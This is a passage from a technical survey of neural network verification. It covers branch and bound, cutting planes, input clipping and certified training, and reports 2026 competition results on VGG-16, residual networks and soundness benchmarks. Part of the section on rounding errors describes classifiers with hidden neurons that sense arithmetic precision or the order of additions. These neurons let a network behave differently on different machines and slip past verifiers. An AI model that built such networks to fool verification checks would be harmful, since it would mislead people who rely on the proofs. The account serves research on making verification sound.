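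Standard implementations ran out of memory at about 170,000 neurons. GPUPoly proved robustness for a 34-layer residual network with a million neurons in 34.5 milliseconds, though it is incomplete and does no splitting. Convolutional layers reduce the work because each neuron depends on only a window of the input, but the saving shrinks with depth as the windows grow. A neuron in VGG-16's last convolutional layer depends on a square 196 pixels wide, which is most of the input image. Fully connected layers have no such saving, and for n of them with N neurons each, Müller and colleagues put the work at n²N³ operations. Doubling the width therefore multiplies the work of bounding by eight, and doubling the depth multiplies it by four.

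Interval bounds need far less memory because they store only two numbers per neuron, or about 26 megabytes for VGG-16's first layer, but they don't account for cancellations between neurons.

During branch and bound, the slopes that α,β-CROWN stores replace the weights and coefficient matrices as the main memory problem. It tunes the slope of each unstable neuron's lower line separately for every subproblem and must store them all. For the digit classifier with six layers of 256 neurons, Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the weights took 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes, with 4,096 subproblems in each batch. Dividing the weights between two graphics cards cut peak memory by 34 to 39 percent when computing only bounds for very wide networks, but did not reduce it during the search on this classifier. A larger network therefore leaves room for fewer subproblems at a time, which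 slows the search.

### Why splitting pixels does not help

Input splitting does not branch on unstable neurons, but it produces too many boxes to check, and this problem is far worse for photographs than for the small pictures discussed earlier. Halving the range of each of VGG-16's 150,528 inputs once gives 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ boxes, a number with 45,314 digits.

Halving the range of a single pixel value barely tightens the bound. If a neuron gives all 150,528 inputs equal weight, halving one input's range narrows the neuron's range by about 0.0003 percent. The lowest point of the linear bound lies in one of the two halves, and in that half the bound improves only because the neurons' ranges are slightly narrower.

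### Bounding many subproblems at once

Bunel and colleagues noted in 2020 that solving linear programs was a bottleneck for branch and bound that could become much worse as networks grew. Beta-CROWN, described in the first section, replaces most of these programs with matrix multiplications on a graphics processor.

The software behind α,β-CROWN can bound up to hundreds of thousands of subproblems in one pass, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin. This speeds up the search but does not change how the tree grows with network size. In the worst case, a program that runs a thousand times faster can handle only ten more unstable neurons in the same time.

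A search can stop early if the property is false. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) looks for violations by optimising over values that satisfy the ReLU equations exactly, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 it found markedly lower output values than a standard attack did. This helps to refute false properties, but it doesn't shorten the proof of a true one.

### Cutting planes and learned conflicts

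A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that every relevant computation of the network satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. An example is ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂. Cuts tighten the relaxation by connecting neurons that it treats separately. This raises the bounds, so the search needs fewer splits.

GCP-CROWN, a 2022 extension of Beta-CROWN, adds cuts to bound propagation. It can take them from an integer-programming solver, which becomes slow on large networks. BICCOS, which Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, list among that year's additions to α,β-CROWN, obtains them from the search itself. Suppose the program has proved the property for the case in which neurons 3 and 9 are on and neuron 7 is off. No counterexample can have this combination. If δ is 1 for a neuron that is on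 and 0 for one that is off, every counterexample satisfies

δ₃ + δ₉ + (1 − δ₇) ≤ 2.

The program then tries to drop assumptions that the proof didn't need. If the proof holds without the assumption about neuron 9, the cut becomes δ₃ + (1 − δ₇) ≤ 1. This excludes a quarter of all on/off combinations instead of an eighth and can tighten the bounds in branches the search has not reached yet.

NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the 2026 competition, also learns from closed cases. It adapts conflict-driven clause learning, a logical technique from solvers for problems such as 3SAT. When it finds that a combination of neuron states is impossible, it records the combination and skips every later subproblem that contains it. For example, if neuron 3 cannot be on while neuron 7 is off, any branch that turns neuron 3 on can also turn neuron 7 on without a split. Recording these combinations reduces the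 number of subproblems, while a BICCOS cut mainly tightens their bounds.

Many other improvements are small compared with exponential growth. BMINER, the method in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, reduced average running time by 17 to 30 percent on 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems. Each additional level of splits doubles the size of a full search tree, so a 30 percent saving offsets only about half a level.

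### Tightening the ranges in each subproblem

Each split narrows the set of possible inputs, so in principle it could narrow the range of every neuron. Verifiers such as GenBaB do not recompute these ranges after each split, because hidden neurons outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, where recomputing the ranges can take 10 seconds per subproblem.

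Clip-and-Verify reuses the linear bounds that the program has already computed. If a split assumes that an inner neuron is at least 0, the neuron's stored upper bound must be at least 0 as well, and this is a linear condition on the input. Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1] and the condition is x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ must be at least 0, and the same holds for x₂. The program can shrink the box to [0, 1] × [0, 1]. A neuron with the input

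z = x₁ + 2x₂

had the range [−3, 3] and was unstable. Over the smaller box its range is [0, 3], so it is now stable and needs no split. In the network with 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, updating the ranges in this way takes 0.3 seconds instead of 10.

Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. It works less well when a condition involves thousands of pixels, because the other pixels can usually compensate for any one of them and the box hardly shrinks. Complete clipping instead minimises z over the inputs that satisfy the condition. In the example it adds β(1 − x₁ − x₂), the same device as in Beta-CROWN, and minimises over the original box:

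β − |1 − β| − |2 − β|.

This function of β is made of straight pieces that meet at β = 1 and β = 2, so the program only has to check the corners. At β = 2 the value is 1, the true minimum of z. When there are several conditions, the program adjusts one β at a time. In tests inside the search, this method was about 880 times as fast as a commercial linear-programming solver, with similar accuracy.

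Clipping reduced the number of subproblems most on small control networks, where α,β-CROWN splits inputs. On one benchmark, complete clipping reduced the number from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the total time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds because each subproblem took longer. On another benchmark, nn4sys, it halved the number of subproblems but nearly doubled the time. Clipping helped most on the hardest case, the stability of a simulated drone over a large region. α,β-CROWN did not finish in three days without clipping, but finished in 29 hours with complete clipping, after about 1.5 billion subproblems.

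The gains are smaller on image classifiers, where the program splits neurons. Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on the same hardware. The table gives the percentage of cases proved, and the last column gives the percentage that could be true because no counterexample was known:

| Networks | Beta-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 71.0 | 71.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
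| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 42.0 | 47.5 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 53.0 |
| Larger convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 65.0 |
| Competition benchmark oval22, CIFAR-10 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |

On the small networks, cuts closed much of the gap and clipping added little. On the larger network, all the methods together settled only a quarter of the cases that Beta-CROWN had left open. Clipping also works with curved functions. On a small vision Transformer, it raised the share of cases proved from 59 to 61 percent and halved the average time.

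### Training networks that are easy to verify

The remaining countermeasure is to change the network instead of the verifier. Certified training minimises a computed upper bound on the error over the whole perturbation set, which favours weights that give tight bounds. The computed ranges of the neurons' inputs become narrower, so fewer of them contain 0 and more neurons are stable.

The most successful certified training methods use interval bounds, although these are the loosest. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) explain why this works and what its drawbacks are. For two layers without activation functions, interval bounds are exact only if, for each input and output, the contributions through all the hidden neurons have the same sign. The sum-and-difference example doesn't meet this condition, since x₂ reaches the sum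 once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The condition is very restrictive. If no weight is zero, at most 199 of the 10,000 signs in the overall weight matrix of a network with 100 inputs and 100 outputs can be chosen freely.

Training with interval bounds moves networks most of the way towards this condition, which lowers their accuracy on ordinary images. Newer methods therefore apply interval bounds only to small boxes inside the perturbation set, or combine them with adversarial training. These methods give looser bounds but better results, so robustness evidently does not require near-exact interval bounds.

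### Size compared with training and radius

Salman and colleagues' experiments separate size from other causes, because they trained the same small digit classifier in several ways. It has two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The table shows what an exact solver achieved with an hour per image, in percent of the test images:

| Training | Largest pixel change | Error on unaltered images | Proved robust | Wrong or fooled | Unresolved |
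|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 2.1 | 86.5 | 10.2 | 3.3 |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.1 | 51.3 | 20.4 | 28.2 |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 2.1 | 6.0 | 53.4 | 40.7 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 3.3 | 65.6 | 16.3 | 18.1 |
| Certified | 0.1 | 4.1 | 85.6 | 14.5 | 0 |
| Certified | 0.3 | 39.2 | 40.2 | 59.9 | 0 |

In the first three rows only the radius changes, yet the unresolved share rises from 3 to 41 percent. Bunel and colleagues also found that difficulty depends on both the radius and the size of the network. Training matters just as much as the radius. At a radius of 0.1, the solver left 18 percent of the images unresolved for the adversarially trained network and none for the certifiably trained one, whose error on unaltered images was 0.8 percentage points higher. At 0.3, the solver still resolved every case for the certifiably trained network, but that network misclassified 39 percent of unaltered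 digits, so being easy to verify was of little use.

An exact solver can thus fail on a network with 200 hidden neurons, while GPUPoly proved a property of a million-neuron network in a fraction of a second. The number of varying inputs also matters, as shown by the conditional GANs in the previous section, which were very large but mostly solved.

Larger networks are still harder to verify when the other conditions stay the same, as Shi and colleagues' results for wider networks showed. Certified training can reverse this effect. Mao, Müller and colleagues found that widening certifiably trained networks improved the best certified accuracy, while making them deeper did not. Their theoretical explanation is that, in randomly initialised networks without activation functions, the tightness of interval bounds falls exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. *Iterated Narrow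 Networks* also links the difficulty of verification to depth, since its hardness results hold at a fixed small width.

The number of parameters is a particularly poor guide to verification cost. VGG-16's first convolutional layer has only 1,792 parameters but 3.2 million neurons that may need splitting, while its first fully connected layer has about 103 million parameters but only 4,096 neurons.

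## Results on large image classifiers

The largest network in the yearly competition is VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters and sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances of this benchmark, so size alone no longer stops a verifier from running. But the proofs still have to cover changes large enough to matter, and measuring a classifier's robustness takes proofs for hundreds or thousands of images. The best evidence on both obstacles comes from smaller networks.

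### Running on VGG-16

Stanley Bak proposed the VGG-16 benchmark to test how well verifiers work on larger networks. VGG-16 has about 13.6 million ReLU neurons, compared with one million in the residual network that GPUPoly handled in 2020. It also has max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several neighbouring values. A maximum can be written using ReLUs, so the network is still piecewise linear.

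Nine of the thirteen programs in the 2026 competition entered this benchmark. Four of them solved at least one instance, as Ladner and colleagues report:

| Program | Instances proved | Seconds for each of the first 15 | Seconds for each of the last three |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 18 | 9 to 26 | 1,051 to 1,103 |
| Vibecheck | 16 | 35 to 36 | 1,059 for one, two unsolved |
| PyRAT | 15 | 35 to 59 | all unsolved |
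| NeuralSAT | 15 | 46 to 63 | all unsolved |

The 18 instances share a budget of six hours, or 1,200 seconds each on average, so the last three proofs probably finished just in time. Their running times are nearly equal, but branch-and-bound running times usually vary widely between problems, so most of this time may have gone into computing one large set of bounds.

ACT, n2v, nnenum, NNV and SuperSimple solved none of the instances. nnenum runs without a graphics card. Its developers had also entered it for VGG-16 in 2024 and 2025 (Brix et al.; Kaulen et al.). For 2026 they reduced the memory it needs for convolutional layers, but it still finished no instance in time.

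Attacks can find counterexamples on even larger inputs, because they only have to run the network and compute its gradients. A benchmark from Collins Aerospace has 1.2 million input values, eight times as many as VGG-16, though only 1.8 million parameters. All six of its instances have counterexamples, and four programs found one for every instance. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a verifier could prove anything about inputs of that size.

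### What the 18 proofs cover

The VGG-16 instances range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. Ladner and colleagues do not list how many values vary in each instance, or by how much. The last three instances took α,β-CROWN about 40 times as long as the slowest of the others, so they probably allow many more pixels to change.

A change to one pixel leaves most of VGG-16 unaffected. Each neuron in the first layer depends on a 3 × 3 window of pixels, so one pixel influences only nine positions with 64 neurons each, or 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. The influence spreads in later layers, but it reaches at most about 420,000 of the network's ReLU neurons, or 3 percent. Every other neuron has a fixed value, so the verifier never has to relax or split it. If the pixel changes only slightly, many of the 420,000 will be stable too.

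If only one pixel can change, testing every case is also an option. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels for each of three colours, so one pixel has about 16.8 million possible colours. At an assumed rate of 1,000 images per second, a program could run VGG-16 on all of them in less than five hours. If each colour may change by at most one level, there are 27 versions of the image to test. With ten such pixels there are 3³⁰ versions, about 200 trillion, which is too many to test in practice.

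An instance in which all 150,528 input values vary is far harder, but how useful the proof is depends on the radius. If the radius is smaller than 1/255, the set contains no image other than the original that an ordinary file can store. The benchmark's description doesn't mention robustness training, and proofs for networks trained without it tend to fail even at modest radii, as they did on Salman, Yang and colleagues' small digit classifier.

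Eighteen instances are too few to estimate how robust VGG-16 is. They allow different numbers of pixels to change, so they don't measure the success rate for any one kind of change. Even if they were a random sample of one kind of query, 18 proofs out of 18 would imply, with 95 percent confidence, only that α,β-CROWN can prove at least 85 percent of such queries, because 0.85¹⁸ is about 0.05.

### Residual networks for smaller pictures

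Two other benchmarks in the competition let every pixel of a smaller image change. One uses two residual networks for CIFAR-100, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 100 classes, and the other uses one residual network for TinyImageNet. The networks have 17 or 19 convolutional layers and between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. The larger CIFAR-100 network has almost the same layout as ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, but about a third as many parameters. The α,β-CROWN team proposed these benchmarks in 2022 with four CIFAR-100 networks and later kept only the two medium-sized ones.

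The team chose 100 test images at random for each CIFAR-100 network and 200 for TinyImageNet, with a time limit of 100 seconds per image. It first removed every image that CROWN, a plain form of linear bound propagation, could verify without splitting. The team had also trained the networks with CROWN, so a standard residual network would be harder to verify. It kept some images with counterexamples, about 18 percent of the CIFAR-100 instances, to catch programs that report false proofs.

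| Program | CIFAR-100: proved | CIFAR-100: counterexamples | TinyImageNet: proved | TinyImageNet: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 127 | 33 | 139 | 38 |
| Vibecheck | 125 | 33 | 139 | 39 |
| NeuralSAT | 104 | 33 | 100 | 36 |
| Bright | 89 | 33 | 104 | 36 |
| NNV | 93 | 12 | 80 | 10 |
| PyRAT | 88 | 31 | 75 | 35 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 33 | 0 | 35 |

The best program solved 160 of the 200 instances on CIFAR-100 and 178 of the 200 on TinyImageNet. Among instances without counterexamples, the best programs proved 76 percent on CIFAR-100 and 86 percent on TinyImageNet. The networks and the selected images differ between the two datasets, so the results don't show that larger pictures are easier. The percentages are also not certified accuracies, because the team had removed the images that were easiest to prove.

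SuperSimple found nearly all the counterexamples but completed no proofs. Running without a graphics card may partly explain why, because α,β-CROWN completed proofs for some TinyImageNet images in less than a second.

A somewhat longer time limit might not have helped much. On TinyImageNet, Vibecheck finished every proof within 39 seconds and solved nothing more in the remaining minute. Exponential searches tend to behave this way. No other program solved any of the 22 images Vibecheck left open.

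### An object detector and a traffic-sign reader

YOLO is a family of networks that find objects in a picture and draw boxes around them. The competition uses a much reduced YOLOv2. Its input is 52 by 52 pixels, while the original's is normally 416 by 416, or 64 times as many pixels. The α,β-CROWN team also replaced the main part of the original with a much smaller network and trained it adversarially. The output describes 845 boxes, five for each cell of a 13-by-13 grid.

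The verifier has to prove that, after any allowed change, at least one box still reports the right object with a confidence above a set threshold. The condition can be written as h(x) > 0, where h(x) is the maximum over all boxes of

min(confidence − threshold, lead of the right class).

The easiest proof is to find one box that works for every altered picture. If different pictures need different boxes, the verifier has to bound the maximum itself or split the problem into parts that each need only one box.

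α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 instances, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT 64 each, PyRAT 50 and SuperSimple 8. No program found a counterexample. The property is weaker than correct detection, because the network may also report objects that are not there. For a car's camera, a false pedestrian could be dangerous too.

No program proved any instance of another image benchmark. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan proposed its three networks, which read German traffic signs and have between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters. Nearly all their weights are +1 or −1, and their activation is the sign function, which jumps from −1 to +1 at zero. The jump makes tight bounds difficult, because narrowing the input range around zero doesn't close the gap between the relaxation's lower and upper lines the way it does for a ReLU. The lower line must be at most −1 just left of zero and the upper line at least +1 at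 zero, so the gap there is always at least 2.

The proposers chose three images for each network and tested each image at five radii from 1 to 15, presumably brightness levels out of 255. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances. Judging by the order of the instances, eight of the nine unresolved ones have the smallest radius. Verifiers could therefore show that these networks fail under larger changes, but in most cases could not determine whether they withstand a change of one brightness level.

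### How close Vibecheck came

Vibecheck scored 2,278.6 points in the main track, compared with 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 instances, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and received no penalties for wrong answers. The verifier nnenum, which Bak published in 2021 and the same group still maintains, solved 1,378.

Wehbe and Bak wrote Vibecheck with Claude Code, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. The program combines established techniques, such as integer programming and linear bounds with tuned slopes, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its developers call "maybe new". Much of the knowledge needed to write it was therefore already in the literature. Even so, after two months of work, Vibecheck nearly matched a program that builds on years of work by several universities.

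On TinyImageNet, Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN proved the same 139 images, although they are separate programs. The methods they share probably set the limit there, which makes it less likely that a lack of programming effort explains the remaining failures. α,β-CROWN kept a clearer lead on the hardest instances, such as the last two VGG-16 instances.

### Covering a whole test set

Certified accuracy needs a verdict for every image in a test set, including the hard ones. Konstantin Kaulen measured it for six convolutional networks of a type called CNN-7, some of them in a wider version. He trained them with MTL-IBP, a form of certified training that minimises

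(1 − κ) × (loss on attacked images) + κ × (loss computed from interval bounds).

With κ = 0 this is adversarial training, and with κ = 1 it is training with interval bounds alone. Kaulen then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues give the results, here in percent. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy:

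| Dataset and largest pixel change | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 |
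| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 30.17 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 32.36 |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out. They used about 35 days of computing time without producing a verdict.

An image that times out may or may not be robust, so the true share of robust images lies between the certified accuracy and the last column. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this share is between 66.04 and 72.62 percent for the standard network and between 60.28 and 74.61 percent for the wide one. The wide network could therefore be the more robust of the two, even though its certified accuracy is almost six percentage points lower. The ranges also overlap for the other two pairs, so even with 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier could not determine which network in each pair is more robust.

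The timeouts also complicate research on training. Widening certifiably trained networks had helped in Mao, Müller and colleagues' experiments, but in Kaulen's it raised certified accuracy only on TinyImageNet and lowered it on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, the drop on CIFAR-10 could be a real loss of robustness, or the wide network could just be harder to verify. Kaulen argues that complete verification is becoming a major bottleneck, because better training has limited practical value if the resulting guarantees take too much computation to prove.

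Fewer queries timed out at 8/255 than at 2/255, although larger changes usually make more neurons unstable. The likely reason is that training for larger changes puts more weight on interval bounds, which also lowers accuracy. The networks trained for 8/255 classify only 57 to 58 percent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 84 to 85 percent for those trained for 2/255. The TinyImageNet networks misclassify more than half of the unaltered images.

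Kaulen turned 60 of these queries into the competition's Challenging Certified Training benchmark. For each network, he picked two that α,β-CROWN had solved within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that had timed out. The limit in the competition averaged 360 seconds. These were the results:

| Program | Proved | Counterexamples | Solved out of 60 |
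|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 38 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 33 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 11 |

The two easier groups contained 24 of the instances, so α,β-CROWN solved at least 14 of the 36 harder ones. SuperSimple found as many counterexamples as the leading programs, which suggests that in most of the 22 open instances the property holds but no program could prove it.

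Bosman, Berger and colleagues studied robustness distributions, which show how the critical ε, the radius at which a network stops being robust, varies from image to image. Finding the critical ε takes several queries per image, because the verifier has to try several radii. On some CIFAR and GTSRB networks, complete verification took so much computation that it limited how precisely they could measure these distributions. Fitting a standard curve to incomplete results would not be safe, because most of the distributions for adversarially trained networks did not follow a log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the value is normally distributed.

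The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 photographs. If each took 1,100 seconds to verify, like the slowest VGG-16 instances, one graphics card would need about 21 months. A hundred cards would need less than a week, because each image can be verified separately. With a random sample of 1,000 photographs, one card could estimate the share of provable images to within about three percentage points in 13 days.

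The number of images is the easier obstacle, because computing time grows only in proportion to it. Extra machines help much less with an image whose search tree grows exponentially. If most ImageNet photographs timed out at 1/255, a larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the share of timeouts. The competition reports no certified accuracy for ImageNet, and most published figures at that scale come from randomized smoothing, which gives a statistical guarantee instead of a complete proof.

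## Rounding errors and wrong verdicts

A wrong verdict is harder to notice than a timeout because it looks like a valid answer. Bugs or rounding errors in the verifier can cause one. Even a proof that is correct for the network as a mathematical function can fail for the program that runs it, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits.

### The network on paper and the network that runs

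Single precision, a common 32-bit format, keeps 24 binary digits of each number. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring numbers in this format are 2⁻²³ apart, or about 0.00000012, and the computer rounds every result to one of them. Take the network

h(x) = ReLU(x + 2⁻²⁵) − ReLU(x) on [1, 2],

with the property h(x) > 0. Both neurons are always active, so h equals 2⁻²⁵ everywhere, and a verifier that calculates exactly can prove the property without a single split. In single precision, however, 2⁻²⁵ is only a quarter of the distance to the next number, so x + 2⁻²⁵ rounds back to x. The program outputs 0 for every input. The property holds everywhere on paper and nowhere on the computer. In double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, it holds again.

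The order of operations matters too. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use sums such as

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

In single precision, computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. If the computer subtracts 2²⁴ from 2²⁴ first and then adds 1, it gets 1. A neuron may add up thousands of products, and a graphics processor divides that work among many units, so the order of the additions, and therefore the result, can depend on the hardware, the software library and even the number of images in a batch.

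Curved functions add another source of error. The usual standard for floating-point arithmetic requires addition, multiplication and division to return the closest available number, but only recommends this for functions such as exp. Libraries approximate exp and tanh with their own formulas, so their results can differ in the last digits. In the earlier example, h(x) = σ(x) + σ(−x) − 1 is exactly 0 in exact arithmetic. The computed result would also be 0 for every x in [−1, 1] if a library always returned the single-precision number closest to the true sigmoid. If it instead returns the next lower single-precision number for a positive x, the result is typically −2⁻²⁴, and the property h(x) ≥ 0 fails.

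### Networks that behave differently on different machines

Szász and colleagues turned these effects into an attack by giving a digit classifier extra neurons that detect how the computer does arithmetic. One such neuron computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, and the result determines whether the network answers correctly. The classifier got 98.11 percent of test digits right in double precision and 0.11 percent in single precision. Another version reacted to the order of additions. Running in PyTorch on a graphics card, it scored 0.11 percent when it received one image at a time and 98.11 percent when it received ten at a time.

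They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test digits. The verifiers included Beta-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, both part of α,β-CROWN. Every configuration missed the backdoor that reacts to precision, and every one missed the hardest of the three that react to order. (That last backdoor never became active in the eight computing environments they tried, but some orders of addition would trigger it.)

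Careful rounding inside the verifier doesn't solve this. Many verifiers round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, which guarantees that the exact result lies between them. But a computer running the network may add the numbers in a different order and get a result outside those bounds. Suppose a neuron adds up 512 ones, then adds 2²⁴ and subtracts it again. Every step is exact in this order, so the verifier's bounds are both 512. A computer that starts with 2²⁴, adds the ones and then subtracts 2²⁴ gets 0, because each 1 is lost to rounding. A verifier could in principle look for the order that gives the lowest result, but a closely related problem is NP-hard, and Szász and colleagues suspect that this one is too.

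A cruder safeguard is to require a larger margin. In single precision, the error in a sum of n products is at most about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values, regardless of the order in which they are added. For the 25,088 inputs of VGG-16's first fully connected layer, this comes to about 0.15 percent. Actual errors are usually much smaller because many of them cancel. A proof whose margin exceeds the worst possible error also holds for the program, provided that the error bound accounts for the later layers and for the library's exp. The network with the precision backdoor would fail this test, because the bound allows an error of about 6 in a neuron whose exact output is 1. However, the test also leaves some true properties with small margins unproved. Szász and colleagues mention another option, fixed-point arithmetic, which works with scaled whole numbers and keeps the rounding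 error within known limits.

Rounding is therefore mostly a minor problem for ordinary networks with comfortable margins. It matters much more when someone has built the network to deceive the verifier, or when an attacker looks for inputs close to the boundary. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents efficient ways to find inputs on which two verifiers' guarantees fail.

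### Why a finite number of inputs does not help

Exact verification of smooth networks may be undecidable over the real numbers, but a computer can represent only finitely many inputs. If the program running the network always gives the same output for the same input, verifying that program is decidable because one could try every input, as with the occluding squares earlier.

Trying every input is practical for a network with one 32-bit input, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. With two inputs, a computer that performed a billion runs per second would need almost 600 years. For a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, even if each pixel can only stay the same or move one brightness level up or down, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ possible images, a number with 375 digits.

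A solver could reason about the stored bits instead of trying every input, but each multiplication then becomes a circuit with thousands of logic gates, and a network contains thousands or millions of multiplications. Rounding also turns smooth and linear functions into staircases with tiny steps, so the solver can't use the linear programs that make ReLU verification manageable. The result would apply only to one combination of hardware, library and order of additions. If that order varies from run to run, a single input can have several outputs, and the solver has to cover them all.

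### How the competition checks counterexamples

The yearly competition has to decide when a reported violation is real. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by up to a fixed tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues point out, this changes the question. Take

h(x) = 1.00005 − x on [0, 1],

with the property h(x) > 0. The property is true, because h never falls below 0.00005. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, x = 1.0001 would also count as allowed, and h is negative there. One program could prove the property, another could refute it, and both answers could count as correct.

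In 2026 the organisers allowed no tolerance on inputs. They ran the network on each reported input in a fixed software environment. If a valid input produced an output that violated the property without any tolerance, they accepted the counterexample as correct and overruled any proof of the same property. If the output missed a violation by at most 0.0001, the program still received full points, but the result didn't count against programs that reported a proof.

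Contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points. In the example, a program that proves the property gets full marks, and so does one that reports x = 1 as a counterexample, because h(1) = 0.00005 is within the tolerance. However, the organisers no longer treat that counterexample as evidence that the property is false. The contradictory verdicts on the cruise-control benchmark may be such a case, since none of the three programs involved received a penalty.

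The organisers acknowledge that their reference run also involves rounding. A counterexample very close to the boundary could change class with a different version of the software.

### Incorrect results in 2026

Eight of the thirteen programs in the main track had at least one result that the organisers marked as incorrect:

| Program | Incorrect results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 on safeNLP |
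| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54), three others (4) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | Learned shear (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Conditional GANs |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false verdicts, so they overstate how often a program was wrong about a network. Agate's developer, David Shriver, blames a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexample files. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP instances, but its 86 penalties reduced its score on that benchmark to zero.

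The counts can also be too low, because the organisers can detect a false proof only if another program finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". The competition credited it with 204 proofs and marked only two of its results as incorrect. SobolBox earned full marks on two benchmarks, including credit for 79 proofs. Its guesses there matched the leading verifiers' results, but the scoring did not distinguish them from real proofs.

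One remedy is to use problems with known answers. The SAT ReLU benchmark translates 100 random logic puzzles into networks, much as the NP-completeness proof in the first section does. Its designer, Edoardo Manino, knew in advance that 50 of the puzzles have a solution and 50 do not.

SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, tests image-sized networks. Its designers built counterexamples into some of the problems in such a way that standard attacks, which follow the gradient towards a violation, rarely find them. A verifier that wrongly reports a proof can then no longer benefit from everyone else's failure to find the violation. These were the results on its 60 instances:

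| Program | Proved | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

SuperSimple's standard attack found none of the 45 known counterexamples, although it had found all 33 on CIFAR-100. Hiding counterexamples evidently works against simple attacks, but the strongest programs can now overcome it. All eight of NeuralSAT's penalties are on instances for which another program supplied a valid counterexample. No other program gave a verdict on the instance for which α,β-CROWN was penalised, so the likely cause is a counterexample that failed the organisers' check. α,β-CROWN probably made no false claim of robustness here, but the test covers only two simple ReLU networks and is little evidence of how the program handles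 curved functions.

### Two doubtful counts

In their comparison of sigmoid verifiers, Shi and colleagues report that Marabou proved 96 of 100 digits robust for one network, but an attack shows that at most 92 could be. If both numbers refer to the same digits and perturbations, at least four of the 96 proofs are false. A difference in the test images or settings could also explain the conflict.

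The other case is ACT's 200 reported proofs on the vision Transformers, 77 more than α,β-CROWN's. The extra proofs could in principle come from a better method, and no one appears to have published a counterexample to any of them. ACT also checks its bounds against sample runs of the network, though samples can miss a small error. But ACT did not do unusually well on other difficult benchmarks. It proved 35 instances on CIFAR-100, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, and 1 of the 50 true properties on SAT ReLU.

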